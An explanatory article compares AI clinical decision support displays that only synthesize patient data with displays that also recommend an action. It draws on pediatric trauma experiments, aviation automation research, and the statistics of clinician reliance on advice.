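# Showing clinicians synthesized information or adding a recommendation: two designs for AI clinical decision support

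## What a clinician sees under each design

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. Early systems applied rules drawn from the medical literature and local practice. Many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) models, which learn patterns from the records of past patients and apply them to the current patient. Designers of these systems must decide whether the display should recommend an action. An information synthesis display selects, organizes and highlights the patient data that the model uses, and leaves the conclusion to the clinician. An information plus recommendation display does the same but also proposes an action, usually with an estimate of the patient's risk.

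### One child, two screens

Suppose a car hits a seven-year-old girl on her bicycle. In the ambulance her heart rate is 104 beats per minute and her systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) is 108 mmHg. When she reaches the emergency department, her heart rate has risen to 128 and her systolic pressure has fallen to 96. The upper left of her abdomen hurts when a doctor presses on it, and she has become a little drowsy. The doctor leading the team has a few minutes to decide whether she is bleeding badly enough to need a transfusion.

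Her vital signs are inconclusive. *Analysis of Clinical Outcome and Predictors of Mortality in Pediatric Trauma Population* (Yang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) gives normal ranges of 60 to 100 beats per minute and 100 to 120 mmHg for ages seven to twelve, so her heart rate is high and her systolic pressure of 96 is slightly low. The guideline *Splenic trauma* quotes a different rule from the standard trauma course, which sets the lower limit at 70 plus twice the child's age. Her limit under that rule is 84, and her pressure is well above it. Even a normal pressure offers little reassurance, because children's bodies compensate for lost blood. *Management of Pediatric Solid Organ Injuries* reports that fewer than half of the children with liver or spleen injuries who need an early transfusion have low blood pressure. Her shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure, has risen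 from 0.96 to 1.33, above the cutoff of 1.0 that Yang and colleagues list for her age.

An information synthesis screen does this sorting for the doctor:

| Finding | Ambulance | Now | Normal at age 7 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 104 | 128 | 60–100 | High, rising |
| Systolic pressure | 108 | 96 | 100–120 | Low, falling |
| Shock index | 0.96 | 1.33 | Up to 1.0 | High, rising |
| Alertness (3–15 scale) | 15 | 14 | 15 | Low, falling |
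| Abdomen | Not examined | Tender, upper left | Not tender | Abnormal |

Under information plus recommendation the table stays as it is, and two lines appear below it:

> Risk of needing a transfusion: 36% (medium)
>
> Transfusion recommended

The girl and her numbers are invented. The layout follows the displays in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment by Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues that compared the two designs in pediatric trauma care. Physicians who looked at early mock-ups wanted abnormal values and changes over time to stand out, so the final displays showed the number and severity of abnormal findings and used color for changes in vital signs. The risk and the recommendation appeared only after all the patient information.

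### Five kinds of output

The two screens contain five kinds of output between them.

| Output | On the girl's screen | Information synthesis | Information plus recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Heart rate 128 | Yes | Yes |
| Synthesis | Heart rate 128, high, up from 104 | Yes | Yes |
| Risk estimate | 36% | No | Usually |
| Risk level | Medium | No | Usually |
| Recommended action | Transfusion recommended | No | Yes |

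Synthesizing raw data already involves choosing which findings to show and what counts as abnormal. The girl's pressure of 96 is abnormal under the ranges of Yang and colleagues but not under the trauma-course rule. A table can also look complete when findings are missing. If nobody has done an ultrasound of her abdomen yet, the screen has nothing to highlight. Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own displays and suggest showing what the team has not yet collected.

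A risk estimate is a model's estimate of the probability that an event will occur or that the patient will need a treatment. If the girl's 36% is accurate, about 36 of every 100 children with findings like hers would need blood. For comparison, *Indicators of early transfusion in paediatric trauma* cites US data in which about 4% of injured children received a transfusion within 24 hours of admission. But receiving blood is not the same as needing it. Doctors often transfuse patients who do not need blood, as Mastrianni and colleagues note, and other patients bleed to death before any arrives. A model that learns from hospital records who received a transfusion therefore predicts what doctors do, including their mistakes.

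Cutoffs turn a risk estimate into a risk level. The level is quicker to read but less precise. If "medium" runs from 20% to 60%, a child at 22% and a child at 58% get the same label. It can also leave the clinician unsure what to do. One physician whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed said that "medium risk" would only make them wonder, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

To turn a probability into a recommendation, someone has to weigh the two possible mistakes against each other. Suppose a hospital considers withholding blood from a child who needs it four times as bad as giving blood to a child who does not. If *p* is the probability of need, transfusing is the better choice when 4 × *p* is larger than 1 × (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 20%. The girl's probability is 36%, so the system recommends transfusion. If the hospital considered the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold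 would be 50% and the system would advise against transfusing her. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI decision support, argues that a system that recommends actions has to presuppose value judgments. It adds that purely descriptive systems are not neutral either, and the two ways of marking the girl's blood pressure are a small example.

### Where studies draw the line

Researchers disagree about which of these outputs count as "information only". The literature on clinical prediction rules distinguishes an assistive format, which presents a prediction without a recommended action, from a directive format, which includes the action. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* credits these terms to Reilly and Evans. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) use the same terms in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* and classify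 a probability shown alone as assistive. In their trial at a Dutch hospital, one group of anesthesiologists saw each patient's predicted probability of nausea and vomiting after surgery, with no advice about drugs. A later study in the same department added drug recommendations.

The trauma experiment shows a risk estimate only in the fuller design, together with the recommendation. If clinicians decide better with that design, the improvement may come from the estimate, the recommendation, or the combination. The Dutch studies come closer to isolating the effect of the recommendation because they show the estimate in both designs, but neither study tested a synthesis without a risk estimate.

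Other studies draw the line between the two designs differently. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) used calls to a fictitious crisis hotline to compare a "prescriptive" recommendation to send the police with a "descriptive" flag for risk of violence. The flag amounts to a risk level with two values, because its absence is also informative. Adam and colleagues regard numerical risk scores as similar to flags, since neither names an action. They also point out that a score works much like a recommendation when an institution ties it to a fixed action, as some do when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

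The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a hospital trial with 15,965 patients in which physicians received an AI report on the patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and a warning if the predicted risk of death was high. The protocol *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial in 181 primary care practices. Clinicians in one group see a flag for elevated risk, and those in another see the same flag plus alerts that press them to respond by making an active choice and justifying it.

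Designs can also differ only in the kind of advice they give. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid. (Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.) Other displays fit neither design. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues built a screen on which a physician picks a treatment plan and sees how similar past patients fared under it. If one plan is associated with a clearly lower risk, the physician can infer a recommendation even though the screen doesn't state one.

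### One list, two uses

An explanation accounts for a particular model output, for example by showing which inputs weighed most in it. Most research on AI advice has assumed that a recommendation comes first and that any explanation helps the user judge it. One of the displays in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* looked like an explanation, but there was no output for it to explain. It omitted the recommendation and listed only the features that a patient had most in common with similar past patients and the features that set the patient apart.

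In the girl's table, too, "heart rate 128, high, rising" is a fact about her when shown alone, but it reads as a reason for the advice when shown above "transfusion recommended". A physician interviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues valued this chance to "peek under the hood of the model".

A doctor can check the row as a synthesis by taking the patient's pulse again. As an explanation, the row must also be true of the model. If heart rate barely affected the 36%, the row misleads even though the pulse is correct. Some explanations make no sense on a screen without a risk estimate. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes how the output would change with different inputs, such as that the girl's risk would be 21% had her pressure stayed at 108.

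### Trust, reliance and anchoring

Under both designs, the doctor makes the transfusion decision and is responsible for it. Some of the physicians in the trauma interviews worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially if it stayed in the patient's record. The model is sometimes wrong, and its mistakes may be concentrated in the cases where doctors most want help. Sivaraman and colleagues checked their sepsis model against the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that its recommendations were better overall than what the treating clinicians had done. That advantage disappeared for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely.

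A display should therefore influence clinicians when the output is right and leave them able to reject it when it is wrong. Trust is a poor measure of whether a display does this. It is an attitude, which researchers learn about from what clinicians say, and it can differ from reliance, which is behavior, measured by how far clinicians' decisions follow the output. Adam and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts may have thought less of AI advice but still made about as many errors as non-experts when the advice was wrong.

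Over-reliance means following wrong output, such as transfusing the girl because the screen recommends it when she is not bleeding. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, such as dismissing that recommendation when she is bleeding. A doctor whose decision matches the recommendation may not have relied on it, since they may have ordered the blood before looking at the screen. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what clinicians would have done without the output, either from a comparison group or from the same clinicians' answers before they saw it. Clinicians may also rely on only part of a recommendation. Physicians in the sepsis experiment tended to accept the part about fluids but change the part about drugs that raise blood pressure.

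Because of anchoring, the effect of an output depends on when it appears as well as what it contains. Anchoring means adjusting too little from the first judgment or number a person encounters. Suppose the doctor sees the 36% early, and an ultrasound then shows no blood in the abdomen. If that result should lower the estimate to 10% but the doctor stops at 30%, the number on the screen has acted as an anchor. The doctor's own first impression, formed in the ambulance bay, can also be an anchor, and a correct recommendation that appears later may then shift the decision too little.

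### Reading an odds ratio

Many of the experiments report results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

If clinicians get 60 of 100 decisions right without a display and 70 of 100 right with one, the odds of a correct decision are 60/40, or 1.5, without the display and 70/30, or 2.33, with it. The odds ratio is 2.33/1.5, or about 1.56. The number of correct decisions rose by about 17%, from 60 to 70, not by 56%. When an outcome is common, as correct decisions usually are, odds ratios look larger than the underlying change in percentages.

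A small experiment that finds no significant difference between two displays has not shown that they work equally well. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from about 0.87 to 2.79. It includes 1, so researchers would call the difference "not significant", but the data are also compatible with a large benefit. With 1,000 decisions in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from 1.29 to 1.87, and the difference would be significant.

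These intervals treat every decision as independent. Clinician experiments usually collect several decisions from each participant, and a doctor who does well on one case tends to do well on the next. Researchers therefore often use statistical models that allow for differences between participants and between cases.

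## Theories of how each design changes decisions, and their laboratory tests

Long before hospitals had AI models, engineers were comparing displays that inform with displays that advise, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Much of that research uses a framework from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides the work a machine can take over from a person into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. The machine can do more or less of the work within each stage.

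In the case of the girl on the bicycle, the monitor that records her pulse automates acquisition. The table that marks 128 as "high, rising" automates analysis, and the line "Transfusion recommended" automates selection. Software that ordered the blood would automate the last stage. A system can also automate selection to different degrees. It could list several treatments, propose one, or order one unless the doctor vetoes it.

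Information synthesis stops at analysis, while information plus recommendation continues to selection. The risk estimate is harder to classify. A probability that the girl is bleeding would clearly be analysis. "Risk of needing a transfusion: 36%" also describes her condition, but it names a treatment, so a doctor who reads it already has one action in mind.

Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A doctor who is given a recommendation may study fewer of the patient's numbers, or study them only to check the advice. This saves effort when the advice is right, but it leaves the doctor knowing less about the patient and less likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

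### Pilots in icing conditions

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two displays that closely resemble the ones in the trauma study. Their software detected ice on an aircraft. A status display showed where the ice was, and a command display told the pilot how to respond. Location matters because ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back), and the two stalls require opposite responses. A pilot pushes the controls forward to recover from a wing stall and pulls them back for a tailplane stall.

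*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment as part of a larger project that Sarter worked on. The researchers randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to the status display, the command display or no aid, nine to each. Every pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four without ice. The information was correct 70% of the time.

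Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18% of cases when its information was accurate and in 89% when it was inaccurate. If those rates hold across all the approaches, an aid that is accurate 70% of the time leads to stalls in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than no aid. The aid would have to be accurate about 83% of the time to break even. These percentages are rough because each group had nine pilots, but the gap between 30% and 89% is very large.

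Bragg and colleagues pool the two displays in these figures. Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information hurt performance more with the command display, and more when the icing condition was unfamiliar. But performance fell below the unaided level with both displays. The status display's result is not very surprising, because a trained pilot who reads "tailplane" knows which way to move the controls. When a diagnosis determines the action like this, a status display is almost a command. The girl's table leaves the decision more open, because several abnormal findings together don't determine whether she needs blood.

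Sarter and Schroeder name medicine among the fields where status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display when the pilot must respond immediately, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display when a wrong action would be very harmful or there is more time. In trauma care, the decision is urgent and a wrong one can be very harmful, so this rule supports both designs.

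### Do taller trees fall harder?

Automation researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should help more while it works and hurt more when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues looked for the effect in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues write in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that, in the pooled results, more automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer awareness of the situation.

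The meta-analysis expressed these relationships as rank correlations, from −1 (more automation always ranks worse) to 1 (more automation always ranks better). The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. In the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated selection, the correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90. This is the closest the older literature comes to a general finding about the two designs, and it favors stopping at analysis where failures are a serious concern.

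I would not lean on the −0.90 very hard, a cautious reader might say, and the data bear that reader out.

Apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The analysis ranked one condition above another only when the difference was statistically significant, so a correlation near −1 means that the order was consistent but gives little information about the size of the harm. Most participants were students. "Failure" here meant that the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. A confident recommendation to transfuse a child who is not bleeding is a different kind of failure, because nothing on the screen reveals it.

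Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. They compared a manual condition with three degrees of automation in software that guided operators through test procedures. They concluded that their results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model".

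In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested a failure in the plant rather than in the support software. A valve stuck while the software kept working, and good software should help people deal with a stuck valve. The medical equivalent would be a child who starts to bleed while the model's assessment of her is correct. Testing the lumberjack effect requires software that gives wrong advice or becomes unavailable. They also point out that the study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, and that the operators reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation.

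The objection about the valve seems right, and it leaves the study as only weak evidence against the theory. But the theory still lacks evidence from experts, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the evidence from complex settings is ambiguous. Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so performance in them can't be deduced from laboratory averages. For hospitals, this is a reason to test each design on clinicians instead of inferring its effects from its stage of automation.

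### A model of a yes-or-no decision

Simple arithmetic helps show what such tests need to measure. Suppose a clinician facing a yes-or-no decision would be right with probability *h* without advice. A recommendation is right with probability *a*, and its errors are independent of the clinician's. When the two agree, the clinician's answer stands. When they disagree, the clinician switches to the recommended answer with probability *u* if the recommendation is right and *v* if it is wrong. Under-reliance means a low *u*, and over-reliance means a high *v*.

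Advice can help only in the cases where the clinician is wrong and the advice is right, which make up a share *a*(1 − *h*) of the total. It can harm only where the clinician is right and the advice is wrong, a share of (1 − *a*)*h*. The change in accuracy is therefore

*a*(1 − *h*)*u* − (1 − *a*)*hv*

If *h* = 0.56, *a* = 0.75, *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.1, correct advice adds 0.75 × 0.44 × 0.3, or 9.9 percentage points, to accuracy. Wrong advice subtracts 0.25 × 0.56 × 0.1, or 1.4 points. Accuracy therefore rises by 8.5 points, from 56% to 64.5%. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

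| Case | *h* | *a* | *u* | *v* | Gain | Loss | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.4 | +8.5 |
| Worse model | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.8 | +3.8 |
| Worse model, less critical clinician | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| Better clinician | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | +1.3 |

In the second row, advice from a model that is right only half the time still helps, even though the clinician alone is right more often. It helps because the clinician is three times as likely to accept a correction as to give up a correct answer. With these values of *u* and *v*, advice would stop helping only if its accuracy fell below about 30%. If clinicians can't tell good advice from bad, *u* equals *v* and the formula simplifies to *u*(*a* − *h*), so advice helps only when the model is more accurate than the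 clinician.

The icing experiment gives an idea of how high *v* can be. If a landing approach without a stall counts as a right answer, *h* is 0.70. Accurate information raised this to 0.82, which implies a *u* of about 0.4. Inaccurate information lowered it to 0.11, which implies a *v* of about 0.84. These estimates are rough because flying is not a yes-or-no decision and the comparison is between groups of pilots. Still, by these estimates the pilots were about twice as likely to be led into an error as out of one, and a designer who assumed a *v* of 0.1 would have badly misjudged the aid.

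The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the clinician and the AI make errors independently. Sivaraman and colleagues observe that AI tools may be most accurate in straightforward cases, where experts need them least. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong in 20% of cases, instead of the 11% that independence implies, the share of cases in which advice can correct the clinician falls from 33% to 24%. The benefit in the starting case then falls from 8.5 points to 6.7, even though the AI's accuracy is unchanged. The formula also counts every error equally, so a hospital that considers a missed transfusion four times as bad as an unnecessary one would need to calculate the two kinds of error separately.

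A synthesis acts by changing *h*, since it gives the clinician no answer to accept or reject. To match the recommendation in the starting case, it would have to raise *h* from 0.56 to 0.645, which it might do by drawing attention to a falling blood pressure that the clinician would have missed. It can also lower *h* if it highlights a harmless abnormality or leaves out an important finding.

Combining the two designs gains less than the sum of their separate benefits. If a synthesis raises *h* to 0.645 and the clinician then sees the same recommendation, accuracy reaches about 70.9%. The total gain is 14.9 points instead of 17, because a better-informed clinician leaves fewer errors for the recommendation to correct. The two designs also share their inputs. If a nurse mistypes the girl's blood pressure, the table misleads the doctor and the model gives bad advice, so the recommendation is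 no longer an independent check.

### Showing evidence for each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed a form of support meant to change *h*. His "evaluative AI" lets the user pick a hypothesis and then shows the evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. The argument for this design is that people who see one recommendation tend to fixate on it, whether they accept or reject it, while people who can examine several hypotheses keep control of the reasoning. Miller and three co-authors built and tested a version in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024; "XAI" stands for explainable AI).

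Their system measures evidence by comparing how common a finding is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it, and the weights add up. For the girl, with invented ratios, the display might look like this:

| Finding | Times as common in children who need blood | Weight |
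|---|---|---|
| Tender upper left abdomen | 4 | +1.4 |
| Heart rate 128, rising | 3 | +1.1 |
| Slightly drowsy | 1.5 | +0.4 |
| Systolic pressure above 84 | 0.75 | −0.3 |
| All findings | 13.5 | +2.6 |

If 4% of injured children need blood, the odds before any findings are 4 to 96. Multiplying by 13.5 gives odds of 0.56, or a probability of 36%. A doctor who thinks the girl's heart is racing because she is frightened can discount that row. The girl's probability of needing blood is then about 16%, below the 20% threshold at which the hospital in the earlier example would transfuse. A recommendation alone would not have shown the doctor how much the estimate depended on the girl's pulse.

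The addition works only if the findings are independent of each other once one knows whether the child needs blood. Le and colleagues assume this in their test system, but it is false for heart rate and blood pressure, which change together in a bleeding child. A display like this one would therefore count some of the evidence twice.

They tested the approach on members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw that evidence but not the prediction, and the last group saw the evidence for all three price levels. People scored better if they were confident when right and unsure when wrong. Someone who was 80% confident in an answer received a penalty of 0.04 if it was correct and 0.64 if it was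 not.

People who saw evidence for all three levels made better decisions than either of the other groups. They also over-relied less than people who saw the prediction, though they under-relied slightly more. Their written reasons drew more on the evidence and less on what they already knew about houses. That shift would be welcome in a layperson estimating prices, but it might be a loss in an emergency physician, whose own knowledge is often the better guide to anything the model has no data on.

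Two features of the experiment make it hard to apply to a transfusion. First, groups that never saw a prediction were counted as "relying" on it if their answer happened to match. Second, evaluative AI needs more than two options to show its full advantage. With a yes-or-no question, evidence for one answer is exactly the evidence against the other, so displaying both adds no information. Evaluative AI has more to offer a doctor asking why the girl is deteriorating, when a bleeding spleen, a head injury and a collapsed lung are all possible, than one asking only whether to give blood.

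Evaluative AI also suits some ways of thinking better than others. Sivaraman and colleagues contrast two accounts of expert reasoning. In one, clinicians form a few hypotheses and gather information to confirm them or rule them out, which is the process evaluative AI supports. In the other, experts recognize a familiar pattern and consider possible plans one at a time. People under time pressure lean toward recognition, according to research that Mastrianni and colleagues review. A doctor with two minutes may never open the evidence for a second hypothesis.

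Zhang and colleagues, who work with pilots, propose process-oriented support, which helps at each step of a decision. The software organizes information as it comes in and may offer a recommendation, but only near the end, to confirm or challenge what the user already thinks. Sivaraman and colleagues cite this work for the claim that pilots can benefit from a system even when they know it cannot capture everything they consider. The trauma displays follow a similar sequence. Process-oriented support is compatible with either design.

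### Withholding or delaying advice

Advice can improve a decision without helping people learn to make later ones themselves. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) separated these effects in an experiment on nutrition, which Mastrianni and colleagues summarize. Users of a crowdsourcing platform who saw only the AI's explanations, with no recommendation, learned more than people who had no AI support. Users who made a decision first and then saw a recommendation did not, probably because only people given an explanation alone have to work out the conclusion themselves. If the same is true of clinicians, a synthesis could raise *h* even when the software is down, but an experiment on lay users and meals is weak evidence for this.

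Withholding the recommendation is one of several cognitive forcing designs. Le and colleagues list three others: users see the advice only if they ask for it, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs somewhat reduced over-reliance on wrong advice but did not significantly improve overall performance, and that users liked them least.

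The accuracy model may explain this. Mastrianni and colleagues note that asking people for a first answer or delaying the advice can make them less likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct, which lowers *u* along with *v*. If both fall by half in the starting case, the benefit of advice also falls by half, from 8.5 points to about 4.3. Halving *v* alone would add only 0.7 points, and a drop in *u* from 30% to 28% would cancel that gain. With the pilots' figures, however, halving *v* would bring a larger benefit than the whole gain from accurate information. Cognitive forcing therefore makes sense where people often follow bad advice but is mostly a nuisance elsewhere.

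Experts may be hard to persuade once they have reached a conclusion. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own judgment first were less likely to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

The order of advice and answer matters more under time pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues describe three experiments on time pressure, none with experts in the task. In one, Rastogi and colleagues showed people a prediction of a student's performance at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In another, Cao and colleagues asked people to answer spatial and counting problems before seeing advice, and more time made them more willing to drop their own answer and accept the advice. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to whatever came first, as anchoring predicts.

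Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders in a task about choosing medications. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than the others and about as accurately. This favors showing a trauma team the recommendation early, except that the advice in these experiments was equally good at either moment, while in a trauma bay its quality depends on when it is given. A recommendation shown when the girl arrives is made without an ultrasound. Waiting three minutes may raise *a* considerably, but it also gives the doctor time to settle on an answer, which the better advice then has to change. The three experiments don't establish the best time to show the recommendation.

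### Can a display leave values to the clinician?

Another argument for information synthesis is that the doctor and the patient, rather than the software, should weigh the possible mistakes against each other. In *Owning Decisions*, the philosopher Jannik Zeiser describes an attributability gap, which arises when values built into a tool strongly influence a decision but the person deciding has never endorsed them. For example, a system that recommends treatments by predicting what past physicians would have chosen makes their judgments about acceptable side effects look like a fact about the patient. In Zeiser's view, the doctor has to be able to see what the system prioritizes, even if their values happen to match.

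Zeiser argues that values also enter systems that only describe the patient. If software reports that a mole may be cancerous, the doctor and patient can still remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But developers have already decided what the model should predict, which patients' data to use, how to prepare the data and whether the output must meet some standard of fairness. He cites a study of commercial software that classified faces by gender and made the most errors on women with darker skin. Unrepresentative training data caused much of the problem. Such errors can arise without anyone intending them, but avoiding them requires someone to decide which groups the data must represent.

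Zeiser accepts the objection that doctors always depend on other people's judgments, as when they use drug trials without having chosen the outcomes or the patients. But he argues that the values in an AI model are harder to find than those in a published trial, because developers make many choices by intuition and don't record them. He treats attributability as a matter of degree and leaves open how much it matters for any particular decision.

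One way to test the argument is to change a value judgment and see which parts of the girl's screen change. If the hospital decides that withholding needed blood is nine times as bad as giving unneeded blood, rather than four times, the threshold for a recommendation drops from 20% to 10%. A child with a 15% risk, who would have received no recommendation before, now gets "Transfusion recommended." The child's risk estimate, pulse and blood pressure stay the same. The colored marks may change too, because a hospital that is more afraid of missing a bleed has a reason to mark blood pressures as low at higher readings. A pressure that was unmarked before may now be red.

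A synthesis is not free of values, but it depends on them less than a recommendation does. A change in the hospital's priorities alone can reverse a recommendation, but it doesn't affect a well-calibrated risk estimate once developers have chosen what to predict. That choice matters a great deal, since predicting who will receive blood is different from predicting who needs it. Doctors can also disregard a red mark and read the number beside it, which is much easier than working out the assumptions behind a one-line recommendation. But they can't question a finding that developers decided not to display.

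This is also a stronger argument against hidden values in general than against recommendations. The recommendation "Transfuse above 20%, because we consider a missed bleed four times as bad as an unnecessary transfusion" includes its value judgment, so a doctor who disagrees knows exactly what to dispute. A red mark with no stated rule gives the doctor less to dispute. Zeiser's own remedies include making a system's values visible and letting users adjust them, and a recommendation with a visible, adjustable threshold would do both.

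## The direct comparison in pediatric trauma care

Mastrianni and colleagues tested clinicians with trauma training to compare the two designs with each other and with no AI support. Their work began at Children's National Hospital in Washington, D.C., which treats about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms. A surgeon in advanced training and an emergency physician lead the team together, usually from the foot of the bed. A junior surgeon examines the child and calls out the findings while nurses measure vital signs and place intravenous lines.

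The project concerned two decisions the leaders make in the first minutes: whether the child needs a blood transfusion and whether the child needs a neurosurgical intervention (a procedure to treat a brain injury). Severe blood loss and brain injury are two of the most common causes of preventable death in these cases.

### What physicians asked for

The researchers emailed a survey to 79 physicians at the hospital. Nineteen replied, 16 of them senior emergency physicians. The researchers asked what they would consider when an AI system advised on a transfusion. Seventeen (89%) chose the recommended intervention, 15 (79%) the patient's probability of receiving it, and 15 (79%) the patient information the model had used. The same three items ranked highest when the physicians ranked the options. Only three (16%) wanted to know how well the model performed, and only three how its developers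 had built it.

Respondents seemed to favor information plus a recommendation, but the survey is weak evidence of that preference. They could select as many items as they liked, so the percentages don't show what they would give up to get a recommendation. The 60 physicians who never replied may also have been less enthusiastic about AI than the 19 who did.

Interviews with nine emergency physicians revealed more doubt. Each physician described how they judge blood loss and brain injury, sketched their own display and then commented on mock-ups. One mock-up separated the findings for an intervention from those against it, an idea the researchers took from Miller's evaluative AI. Six of the nine preferred the mock-ups that marked abnormal values and changes over time.

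The physicians wanted clear advice and the freedom to ignore it. One found "medium risk" ambiguous and wanted clearer advice. Another hoped to look inside the model to check its advice. A third said of machines, "They're wrong less than humans, but they can still be wrong," and was content with AI as long as colleagues' clinical judgment still counted.

### Twelve cases against the clock

The researchers turned 12 of the hospital's past cases into short videos for the experiment. To find cases that a competent doctor might get wrong, they ran five years of records through two statistical models, one for transfusion and one for neurosurgery, and looked for children whose risk fell in or near the medium range. This produced 28 cases. Two physicians independently reviewed the charts to decide who had really needed blood, and the team dropped four cases on which they disagreed. The team then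 chose six cases that were borderline for transfusion and six that were borderline for neurosurgery. Three children in each set had needed the treatment.

The answer key is weaker for neurosurgery than for blood because it is based on what the surgeons did, not on what two physicians agreed the child needed. A participant who correctly judged an operation unnecessary would have been marked wrong if the surgeons had performed it.

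Each video began with the ambulance crew's report and continued with the examination findings, read aloud over 73 to 108 seconds while the screen showed a vital signs monitor. As a clock counted down, participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to say whether the child needed each of five interventions. The researchers analyzed only the answers on transfusion and neurosurgery. They included the other three interventions, such as a chest tube, for realism.

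Every participant did three cases with no AI support, three with the synthesis and six with information plus recommendation. Both displays showed findings as the voice reported them, and they were identical until it finished. The display with recommendations then added the risk predictions and the two recommendations, one for blood and one for neurosurgery.

The researchers produced the recommendations without an AI model, by taking them from the answer key and reversing some. Across six cases, each participant saw nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, an accuracy of 75%. The risk predictions did come from the statistical models, so a "medium" risk could appear beside either recommendation. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

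All the wrong recommendations were on borderline decisions, because an error in an obvious case would have looked fake. Each participant faced 24 decisions, 15 of them borderline. If the six cases with recommendations included seven or eight of these, a proportionate share, then the advice was right only about 60% of the time on borderline decisions, compared with 100% on clear ones.

Thirty-five clinicians from six US hospital systems completed the experiment: 20 in surgery, 10 in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Twenty-two were still in training. One critical care physician had trouble with the videos, so the researchers left out that person's decisions. The other 34 made 24 decisions each, or 816 in all.

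### Which comparison reached significance

According to Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, participants made the correct decision 55.8% of the time without AI support, 56.3% with synthesized information, and 64.4% with synthesized information plus a recommendation. The first two conditions had 204 decisions each, so they differed by about one correct decision.

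The odds ratios in the last column below come from Mastrianni and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for differences between cases, the two interventions and specialties, among other things. The raw ratios can be calculated directly from the percentages.

| Comparison | Correct decisions | Raw odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis vs. no support | 56.3% vs. 55.8% | 1.02 | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
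| Information plus recommendation vs. no support | 64.4% vs. 55.8% | 1.43 | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |
| Information plus recommendation vs. synthesis | 64.4% vs. 56.3% | 1.40 | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) |

Only the second comparison, between information plus recommendation and no support, is statistically significant. It doesn't show that the recommendation made the difference, even though the synthesis alone didn't significantly outperform no support. The last row compares the two designs directly, and its interval includes 1. Applied to the 56.3% that participants achieved with the synthesis, the interval ranges from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about 17. The data favor adding the recommendation but don't establish that it helps. If the true odds ratio is 1.44, a repeat of the experiment would need about 85 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

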